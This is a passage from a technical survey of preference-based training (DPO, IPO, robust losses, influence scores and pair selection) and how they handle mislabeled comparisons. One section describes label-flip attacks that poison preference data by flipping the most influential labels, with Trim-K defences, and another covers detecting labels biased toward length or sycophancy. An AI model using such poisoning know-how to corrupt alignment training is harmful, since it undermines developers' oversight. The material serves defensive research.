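Many correct pairs of the same kind would outweigh a mistaken one. If the mistaken pair is the only one of its kind, such as one about a rare topic or in an unusual style, no other pairs offset the error, and the reward model may generalize it to everything that looks similar.

In pipelines that alternate between labeling and DPO, an original comparison can affect the policy by both routes, directly in the first round and later through every new label it helped determine. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, then had a reward model label fresh answers for two further rounds of DPO. The final policy won 13.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval when an explicit reward model supplied the labels, and 11.1% when DPO's implicit reward did.

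## Losses designed to limit the effect of a wrong label

DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the rest of the data, and many of those labels are wrong. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put the error rate in common preference datasets at 20% to 40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20%. In response, researchers have proposed many replacement losses. Most keep the direction of DPO's step and change only the weight, which in DPO is $\sigma(-m)$ for a pair with margin $m$.

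### IPO's finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $h_\theta$ defined as in the DPO loss, the IPO loss is zero when the margin is exactly 1/2. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this target is the same for every pair, so IPO pushes the two responses in a near-tie further apart than the true preference warrants and keeps those in a clear-cut pair too close together.

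In the example with ten comparisons between A and B, the best log-odds under IPO equal A's lead in votes, divided by ten and multiplied by $1/(2\beta)$. The table gives the resulting probability of A at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Votes for A and B | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.9998 | 0.88 |
| 10 to 0 | 1 | 0.993 |

Under IPO, each flipped vote moves the log-odds by 1, however the votes are split. Under DPO, the first flip moves them by 4.1, and the flip that makes the vote unanimous makes them infinite. IPO also restores the effect of $\beta$ on a pair with a single vote. At $\beta = 10$, one vote for A raises A's probability to only 0.51 under IPO, compared with 1 under DPO.

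The limit applies to correct labels too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO trains the policy's log-ratio between the two answers toward the reference policy's log-ratio plus a constant $1/(2\beta)$. In the career example, the platitudes' log-probability under the reference policy was 10 higher than that of the five suggestions. At $\beta = 0.1$ the constant is 5, so IPO closes half of that gap and leaves the platitudes about 150 times as probable as the five suggestions.

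IPO limits the influence of a bad pair less fully than writers often suggest. A pair's weight is proportional to $1/2 - m$, so it falls to zero when the margin reaches the target, but it grows without limit as the model more strongly prefers the response labeled worse. At a margin of −4, a pair has nine times the weight it had at zero, compared with about twice under DPO. This growth may seldom become severe, because IPO keeps margins small in general. If correctly labeled pairs settle at a margin of 1/2, a flipped copy of one of them has a margin of −1/2 and only twice the weight it had at the start.

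### Losses that assume a flip rate

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the label flipped. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \text{weight} = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

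With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and turns negative beyond it, so this loss also has a finite target. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO amounts to fitting a soft label of $\sigma(1/2)$, or 62%, on every pair. Conservative DPO would have the same target if its user assumed that 38% of labels were flipped.

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), subtracts the flipped loss instead of adding it:

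$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{weight} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If labels flip at random at rate $\varepsilon$, the average of the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. Robust DPO is easy to confuse with conservative DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives the conservative formula but calls it robust DPO.

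At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, conservative DPO lowers every pair's weight by 0.1, while robust DPO raises it by 0.125. In the earlier case with 10% of pairs mislabeled, those pairs' share of the total weight falls from 86% under DPO to 46% under robust DPO, because the correctly labeled pairs gain the same weight per pair and there are more of them.

In the ten-comparison example at $\beta = 0.1$, a six-to-four vote gives A a probability of 0.96 under conservative DPO and 0.994 under robust DPO. Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels by treating the split as 6.25 to 3.75. If its user assumes a flip rate of 40%, it treats the same vote as unanimous and the log-odds go to infinity. On a pair with a single vote, it keeps raising the log-odds without limit, because the weight can't fall below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Sun and colleagues object that the flip rate is usually unknown, and the gap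 between the published estimates suggests they are right.

Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues derived in 2024 from distributionally robust optimization, needs no flip rate. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and $\beta'$ is a new setting, separate from $\beta$. Each pair's weight is DPO's $\sigma(-m)$ times $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that second factor. The more the model disagrees with a label, the more the second factor discounts it.

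### Bounded and redescending influence

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) use a stronger requirement than a cap on a wrong label's influence. They take it from classical statistics, where an estimator is "redescending" if an outlier's influence returns to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme.

One analysis computes the influence of a small share of flipped pairs on a model trained to the optimum on clean data, as that model's margin on the flipped labels goes to minus infinity. If the gradients of the log-probabilities stay bounded, whether the influence also stays bounded depends only on the weight by which the loss multiplies them. This weight tends to 1 under DPO, to $1-\varepsilon$ under conservative DPO and to $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under robust DPO, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed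 flip rate. Under IPO it grows without bound.

Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence implicit in DPO with one that is less sensitive to outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hölder}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma} - (1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\big]$$

Under the theorem, a flipped pair has a weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^\gamma\,\sigma(-m)$, which goes to zero as the margin $m$ falls. In the loss used for training, both terms are estimated from the same pairs, so the weight has another factor of $\sigma(-m)$, but it still goes to zero.

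Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that only Hölder-DPO is redescending, meaning that the weight of a very wrong pair vanishes, but they appear to be wrong about Dr. DPO. Their proof divides each flipped pair's weight by an average over the flipped pairs alone, so the shrinking factors cancel. Dr. DPO averages over the whole dataset, where clean pairs keep the denominator well above zero, so the weight of a very wrong pair also vanishes under Dr. DPO.

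The table compares the losses at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta' = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. Each weight is divided by the loss's weight at a margin of zero, since the learning rate can absorb any common factor. Where the weight is negative, training lowers the margin.

| Loss | Weight at −4 | Weight at 4 | As the margin falls further | P(A) at 6 to 4, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 0.04 | Levels off | 0.98 |
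| IPO | 9 | −7 | Grows without limit | 0.73 |
| Conservative DPO | 2.2 | −0.2 | Levels off | 0.96 |
| Robust DPO | 1.8 | 0.2 | Levels off | 0.99 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.07 | 0.07 | Goes to zero | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.005 | 0.005 | Goes to zero | 1 |

Conservative DPO turns out to give a badly misfitted pair slightly *more* relative weight than DPO does. Its protection comes from the finite target.

The last column implies that redescending losses, by discounting surprising labels, remove the influence of a lone dissenting vote but give the deciding vote in a close contest more influence than it has under DPO. At these settings, a vote for A and a vote for B always produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions, so the policy moves entirely to the side with more votes. With five votes each, the loss is flat and the policy stays where it started. Changing one vote from B to A then makes the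 policy choose A with certainty, and changing a second has no further effect.

The theorem also covers only a small amount of contamination around a model that is already correct. At the start of training every margin is zero, so each of these losses weights all pairs equally. They start to discount wrong labels only after the correct labels have pulled the margins apart, which is harder when 40% of the labels are wrong.

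### Tests with flipped labels

Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, which left 10,000 training pairs, and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Over ten runs, Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. The selection of pairs suits the method, because once pairs with similar scores are removed, a good model should assign a very low probability to every flipped label.

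They also trained two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data.

| Loss | Ministral-8B win rate | NeMo-12B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The losses rank in the same order for both models. That order fits the weights better than it fits the verdicts on which losses are redescending, since Dr. DPO beats the losses that only level off. Robust DPO gained nothing here, although it is designed to correct for random flips. Without scores for unflipped labels, it is hard to say how much of the damage any of these losses prevented.

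Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) ran a similar test in *PLC-DPO*. Their method compares each pair's current margin with a running average to judge whether the label is right or reversed, or the pair is a tie. It then mixes the normal DPO loss, the flipped loss and a loss that shrinks the margin. The competing methods included ROPO, an earlier method that suppresses uncertain pairs and periodically filters the data. Cho, Ahn and Yun trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with 5% to 30% of labels flipped, and used a reward model to compare the results with those of DPO trained on the original labels.

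| Loss | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| ROPO | 56% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |

These win rates come from 80 prompts, so each has a standard error of five or six points, and the rise at 20% is probably chance. The fall in Dr. DPO's score is too large to be chance, so its discount evidently did not protect a small model from randomly flipped labels on this dataset.

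A loss's success in one such test also does not reliably predict its success in another. Cho, Ahn and Yun compared the losses with DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO, and Dr. DPO had 50.3%. ROPO, which was steady in the flip test, averaged 46.7% and fell to 12.7% in its worst case.

Losses that limit the effect of wrong labels can reduce performance when no errors have been added to the labels. Sun and colleagues trained on pairs that a strong reward model had relabeled, then measured length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 46.8 and IPO 38.3. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, IPO was slightly ahead, at 24.0 against 22.5. Unlike IPO, which uses the same target margin for every pair, their own method sets a larger margin for pairs on which the model is already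 confident.

Random label flips are easier to handle because they partly cancel out. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) tested errors that all favour longer answers. They took UltraFeedback pairs with very unequal lengths and marked the longer answer as preferred, until such pairs made up 30% of the data. Llama-2-7B trained with robust DPO then produced the longest answers, averaging 450 tokens against 407 for DPO and 366 for conservative DPO. It also had the highest win rate as judged by GPT-4, at 57% against 36% for DPO, though some of that could be due to a bias toward long answers in the judge.

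Robust DPO's formula may explain the length. Once the model has learned to favour longer responses, it predicts the biased labels correctly, and DPO would nearly stop training on them. The constant in robust DPO's weight keeps them influential. None of these losses can discount a wrong label that the model has learned to predict. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports better results under both random and length-based flips for GAPO, a loss that reduces the weight of pairs whose margins are fragile under a small change to the model. However, the paper's main measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons, not the behaviour of the finished policy.

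### Finding the wrong labels

A loss that ignores wrong labels can also help to find them. After training with Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the share of correct labels from the probabilities $\sigma(m)$ that the model gives to the observed labels:

$$\text{share correct} \approx \overline{\sigma(m)} \times \frac{\sum \sigma(m)^{\gamma}}{\sum \sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}}$$

The bar marks an average over the dataset. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong label a probability of 0, the formula returns the exact share. They then flag the least probable labels, up to the estimated number of errors.

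This formula gave an estimate of about 25% wrong labels for Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using the small model Phi-2. The figure matches earlier reports of inconsistency in that dataset, but the estimate also rises when the model is merely uncertain. Suppose no label is wrong, and a model gives a probability of 0.9 to half of the labels and 0.5 to the other half, where the two answers are equally good. At $\gamma = 2$, the formula still gives an error rate of 13%. The estimate also depends on $\gamma$. In the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, it was 24% at $\gamma = 2$ and 44% at $\gamma = 8$.

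When Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged HH pairs, they found many in which the model should have refused the prompt but both answers supplied the information. Labelers had ranked such pairs inconsistently. "Mislabeled" doesn't seem the right word for these pairs, since neither answer should be preferred. InstructGPT's labelers, working on other data, disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, so the quarter of HH labels that were flagged may reflect no more than ordinary disagreement.

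Removing the flagged pairs still improved results for every loss tested, and plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. For a developer who can train twice, the robust loss may be more useful for filtering the data than as the final objective.

### Trimming by potential impact

In October 2026, the group that published the label-flip identity proposed a defence that does not use margins. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers log-linear policies, for which flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by a constant amount. The length of that shift for pair $i$, $s_i = \beta\,\lVert\Delta\psi_i\rVert$, is the same whichever answer is labelled as preferred, so a developer can compute it before training without knowing which labels are wrong. Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest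 $s_i$. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight, most strongly for the largest shifts.

Suppose an attacker flips at most $K$ of $N$ labels. Number the pairs from the largest shift to the smallest. Yang, Xu and Lai prove that the gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} + K s_{(K+1)}\Big) + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

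The part divided by $N$ comes from deleting pairs whose labels may have been right, and the rest comes from flipped labels among the remaining pairs. Dividing the bound by a lower limit on the curvature gives a bound on the distance between the trained parameters. Half the square of that distance bounds the KL divergence between the policies.

This bound for Trim-K is never smaller than the bound for plain DPO. With no defence, $K$ flips can shift DPO's average gradient by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}$, and the Trim-K bound includes this same quantity as one of its terms. A tighter version of the theorem uses the actual change that deletion makes to the clean gradient. It can give a smaller bound than plain DPO's if the deleted pairs resemble the rest, but it can't be computed without the clean labels.

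In experiments, trimming protected the policy much more against some attacks than others. Yang, Xu and Lai trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence from a policy trained with DPO on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest potential impact, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best possible case for trimming, because the attacker flipped the pairs that the defence deletes. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, with the same quadratic regularizer on every method, trimming lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. At smaller attack budgets, losing good data sometimes did more harm than trimming prevented.

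### Errors and minority views

A label can contradict the majority because the labeler made a mistake or because the labeler disagrees. If everyone prefers A but one label in ten is a mistake, the dataset is the same as if one person in ten prefers B. A loss that uses only this dataset therefore produces the same policy in both cases. Making the loss more robust to mistakes also reduces the influence of labelers who disagree with the majority.

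DPO's heavier weight on dissenting labels lets the policy reproduce a six-to-four split in the labels when $\beta = 1$ and the reference is uniform. At the settings in the table, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO erase the minority preference. PLC-DPO can go further and train on the reverse of a labeler's stated preference. Trim-K at least does not single out dissenting labels, because its score does not depend on which answer won.

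Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the majority view is the true target, and more specifically that a model trained on clean data would assign very low probability to the flipped labels. They defend this assumption for tasks such as removing toxic language or following instructions, where people mostly share a standard. They call it inappropriate for opinion and deliberation, where they instead recommend methods that protect under-represented groups.

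Cho, Ahn and Yun partly protect minority views with a tie category, which weakens a contested pair's effect on training without reversing it. They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 where the labelers were unanimous, 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most called it a tie. The weight rises in the intended order, but the differences are too small to protect many minority views. They also acknowledge that a model which judges its own training labels may confirm its early mistakes. With 20% of labels flipped, the method gave a flipped pair a higher "reversed" weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

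Extra information about the labels would help more than another weighting formula. Afzali and colleagues use a small additional dataset that is rich in one known bias, such as a preference for length, and train the policy away from what it would learn from that dataset. At 30% length bias, their method produced the shortest answers of the methods they compared and had a win rate of 49%, compared with 36% for DPO. The method requires the developer to decide beforehand which preferences count as errors.

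## Attribution and selection studies: which comparisons matter to each algorithm

Hölder-DPO flags a label as wrong when the trained model assigns it a low probability, which fails if the model has learned the labelers' mistake. Influence scores can avoid this problem because they rely on a small validation set of comparisons that the developer trusts. Each training pair's score estimates whether the pair raises or lowers the error on that set. Several groups have computed such scores on real language models, then dropped, kept or relabeled examples and trained again. The results are hard to compare directly across algorithms, because the groups scored human comparisons for reward models and DPO but scored answers written by the policy for PPO.

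### Scoring comparisons in a reward model

Min and colleagues worked with a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, in which they trained only 42 million added parameters. Inverting a Hessian of that size is still impractical, so they used DataInf, an approximation that builds an easily inverted matrix from each pair's gradient $v_i$ and averages the inverses:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(I - \frac{v_i v_i^{\top}}{\lambda + v_i^{\top} v_i}\Big)$$

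Here $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. Averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average introduces an error, but it reduces the calculation to inner products between gradients. Storing the gradients of 100,000 pairs would take 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, giving them random signs and summing them in bins, which roughly preserves the inner products. Scoring 100,000 pairs then took about 11 hours, compared with 29 hours using DataInf alone.

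The first test of the scores used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset, with 6.56% of the labels flipped to favor the longer answer. The validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which labelers had preferred the shorter answer. A training pair gets a bad score if giving it more weight would raise the loss on the validation pairs. A second test concerned sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user), with 4.17% of labels flipped and 171 validation pairs.

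The AUC measures detection as the chance that a random flipped pair has a worse score than a random unflipped one. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while the other scoring methods reached about 0.6. One of those methods used the probability that the reward model gives to the observed label, the same signal most of the robust losses rely on. GPT-4o, which judged the pairs after seeing three examples, found fewer flipped labels at the same rate of false alarms.

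Length detection may explain part of this success, since every flipped pair favored the longer answer and every validation pair favored the shorter one. But a rule that flagged every training pair with a longer chosen answer would have an AUC of only about 0.65 to 0.70, judging by how often HH labelers prefer the longer answer. The scores evidently reflect more than which answer is longer, although a rule that also used the size of the length difference might come closer to their AUC.

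Scores are relative to the validation set, so the same pair can look harmful against one set and helpful against another. Fifty validation pairs were enough for accurate detection, but switching to pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, lowered the AUC to 0.620.

Min and colleagues also scored the original HH labels, then asked people to check the 100 worst-scoring pairs and 100 random pairs for length bias.

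| Pairs | Mislabeled | Tie | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worst scores | 47 | 15 | 38 |
| 100 random | 13 | 18 | 69 |

A bad score is therefore good evidence of a problem, but more than half of the worst-scoring pairs were not mislabeled.

Another of their experiments suggests that changing many labels can have little effect on a reward model. They simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218 pairs and weighs qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently. They then used influence scores measured against Alice's labels to adjust Bob's weights. Bob's agreement with Alice started at about 73% and rose by 15.8%, so roughly a thousand of his labels improved, but the reward model's validation accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

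### Why the highest-scoring pairs are not the best for DPO

With DPO, the same kind of score can describe a comparison's effect on the policy itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, simplified the influence function by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves

$$\text{score} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),\; \bar g\,\big\rangle$$

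where $\bar g$ is the direction that lowers the average validation loss fastest. The factor in front is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, and the inner product measures how well its push lines up with the validation pairs. A high score means that one training step on the pair would help the validation set. Without the Hessian, the score describes that step and not the finished model.

One study trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five epochs on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After each epoch, it scored every training pair against 3,000 validation pairs, split the training pairs into three equal groups by score, and continued training on each group separately.

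The low-scoring group raised the loss on held-out test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero, as one would expect. The high-scoring group lowered the test loss at first, but the loss later rose while the average margin kept growing. Only the middle group lowered the loss steadily.

Loss and average margin can both rise if the margins of a few pairs rise a lot while those of many fall a little. Suppose five test pairs each have a margin of 1. If one rises to 9 and the other four fall to 0, the average margin goes from 1 to 1.8, but the average loss goes from 0.31 to 0.55. Most of the first pair's gain has little effect on the loss, because moving its margin from 4 to 9 lowers its loss by less than 0.02.

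Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high-scoring pairs overfit the validation set, which is an imperfect guide because its labels are subjective too. They propose a truncated influence function, which keeps pairs with middling scores and drops both extremes. Their explanation may be right, but a simpler one is that the scores went out of date as the model changed. Each score predicts the effect of a single training step, and the first steps on the high-scoring group did lower the test loss, which rose only later.

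Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with higher margins tend to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.67 for the Llama model. This is compatible with the gradient analysis, in which pairs with low or negative margins have the largest weights in DPO, because the score has a sign. A mislabeled pair can have a large influence in the wrong direction, which gives it a very low score.

Even for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring 5,000 pairs took ten hours. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues used two faster substitutes, the pair's margin and how much lower the pair's loss is under a second model trained on the validation set. Computing both took five minutes. They kept pairs with intermediate values on both measures, ran DPO on them and compared the resulting models with the SFT model on AlpacaEval.

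| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B win rate | Qwen3-8B-Base win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by an external reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% with middling values | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% left out | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Training on only the left-out pairs still improves on the SFT model, with a win rate above 50%. Adding them to the selected pairs, however, lowers the Llama model's win rate from 87.1% to 78.4%. The same comparisons can therefore help or harm depending on the rest of the training data.

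Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair's value also depends on the model. Their method selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models of the same family. This is suggestive, but proving that a particular pair helps one model and harms another would require training both models with and without it.

### Scoring the policy's own answers in PPO

PPO alternates between having the policy write a batch of answers, called rollouts, and updating the policy on them. Removing one rollout would change every later batch, as with the learners that Rege studied, but an influence function treats the other examples as fixed. Sampling is also an obstacle because a sampled answer has no ordinary derivative with respect to the model's parameters.

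*A Snapshot of Influence* avoids the problem by considering one round at a time. It uses TracIn, a method that multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of a target and sums the results over the training steps. The target can be the log-probability of an action or an estimate of the expected reward. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the most harmful records were typically ones in which the algorithm had credited a bad move or penalized a good one.

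The same paper applies the method to RLHF, with GPT-Neo-2.7B learning to write less toxic text. Before each update, the researchers dropped the rollouts with negative scores, about half of them. The model needed fewer than half as many rounds to overtake standard PPO, and total running time fell to about a quarter. In traditional reinforcement learning tasks, dropping every negative record often worked less well than dropping only some, probably because the effects of separate records don't simply add up. According to the paper, the scores also lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a developer can't use them to determine what the final model would have been like without a given rollout.

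*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies a similar filter, called I-PPO, to reasoning problems. I-PPO compares each rollout's gradient with the gradient of an SFT loss on human-preferred solutions. It discards rollouts whose gradients point against the SFT gradient and weights the rest by their alignment scores. On GSM8K, a set of basic mathematics problems, exact-match accuracy was 5.7 to 12.6 points higher than with plain PPO across five models. However, I-PPO gets information from the preferred solutions that plain PPO lacks, so removing bad rollouts may not account for the whole gain.

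*RL-IF* (2026) allows later rollouts to change along with the policy. In a test on FrozenLake, a grid game, researchers used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of deleting single records. These estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with RL-IF's scores and 0.54 with TracIn's. The TracIn correlation had a standard error of 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance. A language model is also far harder to track than a grid game.

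### The gap between a comparison and an RLHF policy

It is tempting to chain the two kinds of score together. Let $w$ be the weight of one comparison in the reward model's training data, $r(y)$ the reward model's score for a rollout $y$, and $f$ some behaviour of the final policy. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{df}{dw} = \sum_{y} \frac{\partial f}{\partial r(y)}\,\frac{dr(y)}{dw}$$

where the sum covers every rollout in the PPO run. The existing studies measure neither factor. Min and colleagues' scores concern the loss on held-out pairs, and those in *A Snapshot of Influence* and I-PPO concern dropping a rollout. A comparison instead leaves the current rollouts in place and changes their scores, which then changes the rollouts in later rounds.

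In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) come closest to scoring the same comparisons under every method. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 HH pairs, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with either PPO or DPO. They computed DataInf scores for each step, but for PPO they used the reward model's loss because they could not attribute the policy's behaviour directly. They also divided each step's scores by the largest score in that step, so the results can show whether a few pairs dominate a step, but not whether a pair matters more under PPO than under DPO.

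Their behavioural tests are easier to compare. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 with both algorithms, and the SFT step caused most of the increase. The share of immoral actions that models failed to recognize fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. Leakage of private information rose mainly in the PPO or DPO step. So for some behaviours, the comparison data affected models more when they imitated its responses in the SFT step than when they learned from the comparisons through PPO or DPO.

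No published study seems to trace one comparison all the way to an RLHF policy. There may be a shortcut, though. If PPO reached the closed-form optimum, raising each answer's score by $\delta(y)$ would change its log-probability by about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\delta(y) - \bar\delta\big)$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average over the policy's own answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, a comparison that added 0.01 to the scores of half of the policy's answers would make those answers about 5% more likely. A researcher could sample answers from the finished policy and use the reward model's influence function to estimate $\delta$ for each one. Real PPO runs stop short of the optimum, so the researcher would still need to retrain both stages to check the result.

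Some evidence shows how groups of comparisons affect both the reward model and the policy trained with it. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs with large reward differences. Both the reward models and the resulting RLHF policies improved, and the finding also held for DPO.

### Easy pairs or hard pairs

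A pair with a large reward difference is easy because one answer is plainly better. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues compared easy and hard pairs in reward modeling, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. They assumed access to an oracle reward model, which gives the true scores, so that difficulty was measured the same way in all three.

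Easier pairs consistently gave better results, particularly with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset. This is the most direct comparison of which pairs matter to each algorithm, and it suggests that broadly the same pairs are useful across algorithms. It does not show that any one pair influences each algorithm equally strongly.

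Other studies reach different conclusions, partly because they define difficulty differently. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used validation loss to rank pairs by difficulty. Leaving out the difficult pairs improved DPO for all four models and both datasets tested, while the order of the easy pairs made little difference. They argue that the difficult pairs did harm because they exceeded the model's capacity. But the improvement was larger on UltraFeedback, which contains mislabeled pairs, than on a cleaner dataset, so some of the difficult pairs were probably just mislabeled. *Less is More* (2025) also favors pairs with large margins for DPO, on the grounds that noisy labels shrink the learned parameters.

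By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects the 10% of pairs with the smallest DPO margins and finds that these are the better choice. A small margin can mean that the answers are nearly equal, that the label is wrong, or that the model has not yet learned something useful. How often each occurs depends on the dataset and on when the margin is measured during training, so the same selection rule could work on some datasets and fail on others.

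*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that GRPO improves most with the hardest examples, meaning prompts that the starting model rarely answers correctly. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. If the model answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, a group of eight answers is entirely correct about two-thirds of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from the group because the rewards are all equal. This result need not contradict Wibisono and colleagues, because a prompt can be too easy for GRPO even if a comparison between two answers to it has a clear and useful label.

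### How much a label can teach

Theory gives a reason to prefer fairly easy pairs, though not the very easiest. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ask which pairs a developer should send to labelers, given that generating answers is cheap and labeling them is expensive. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy trained on a given number of labels falls short of the best policy. The choice of pairs affects both bounds only through a single information matrix. For a logistic loss, the standard matrix of this kind averages one term per pair:

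$$\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta m\,\nabla_\theta m^{\top}$$

The factor $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ is largest when the two answers are equally likely to be preferred, because a predictable label provides little information. The rest of the term grows with the difference between the two answers. Very different answers often have a large reward difference, so the first factor tends to shrink as the rest of the term grows.

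Suppose that answers differ in only one feature and that the reward is proportional to it. The information in a pair with reward difference $m$ is then proportional to $m^2\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. This peaks at a difference of 2.4, where labelers choose the better answer 92% of the time. A pair at the peak provides more than seven times as much information as one with a difference of 0.5, and 2.6 times as much as one with a difference of 5. This could help explain why some studies favor easy pairs and Zhang and colleagues favor middling ones, although a language model has far more than one feature to learn.

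In log-linear models, the average of these terms is also the Hessian in the influence function, so a pair that resembles many others has little influence under any of these logistic losses.

Han and colleagues tested their selection method with DPO on film reviews and HH dialogues, where it made better use of a limited number of labels than common rules of thumb. Their theory also suggests a drawback of Trim-K, since the pairs it deletes can be especially informative when their labels are correct.

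### When one vote changes another prediction

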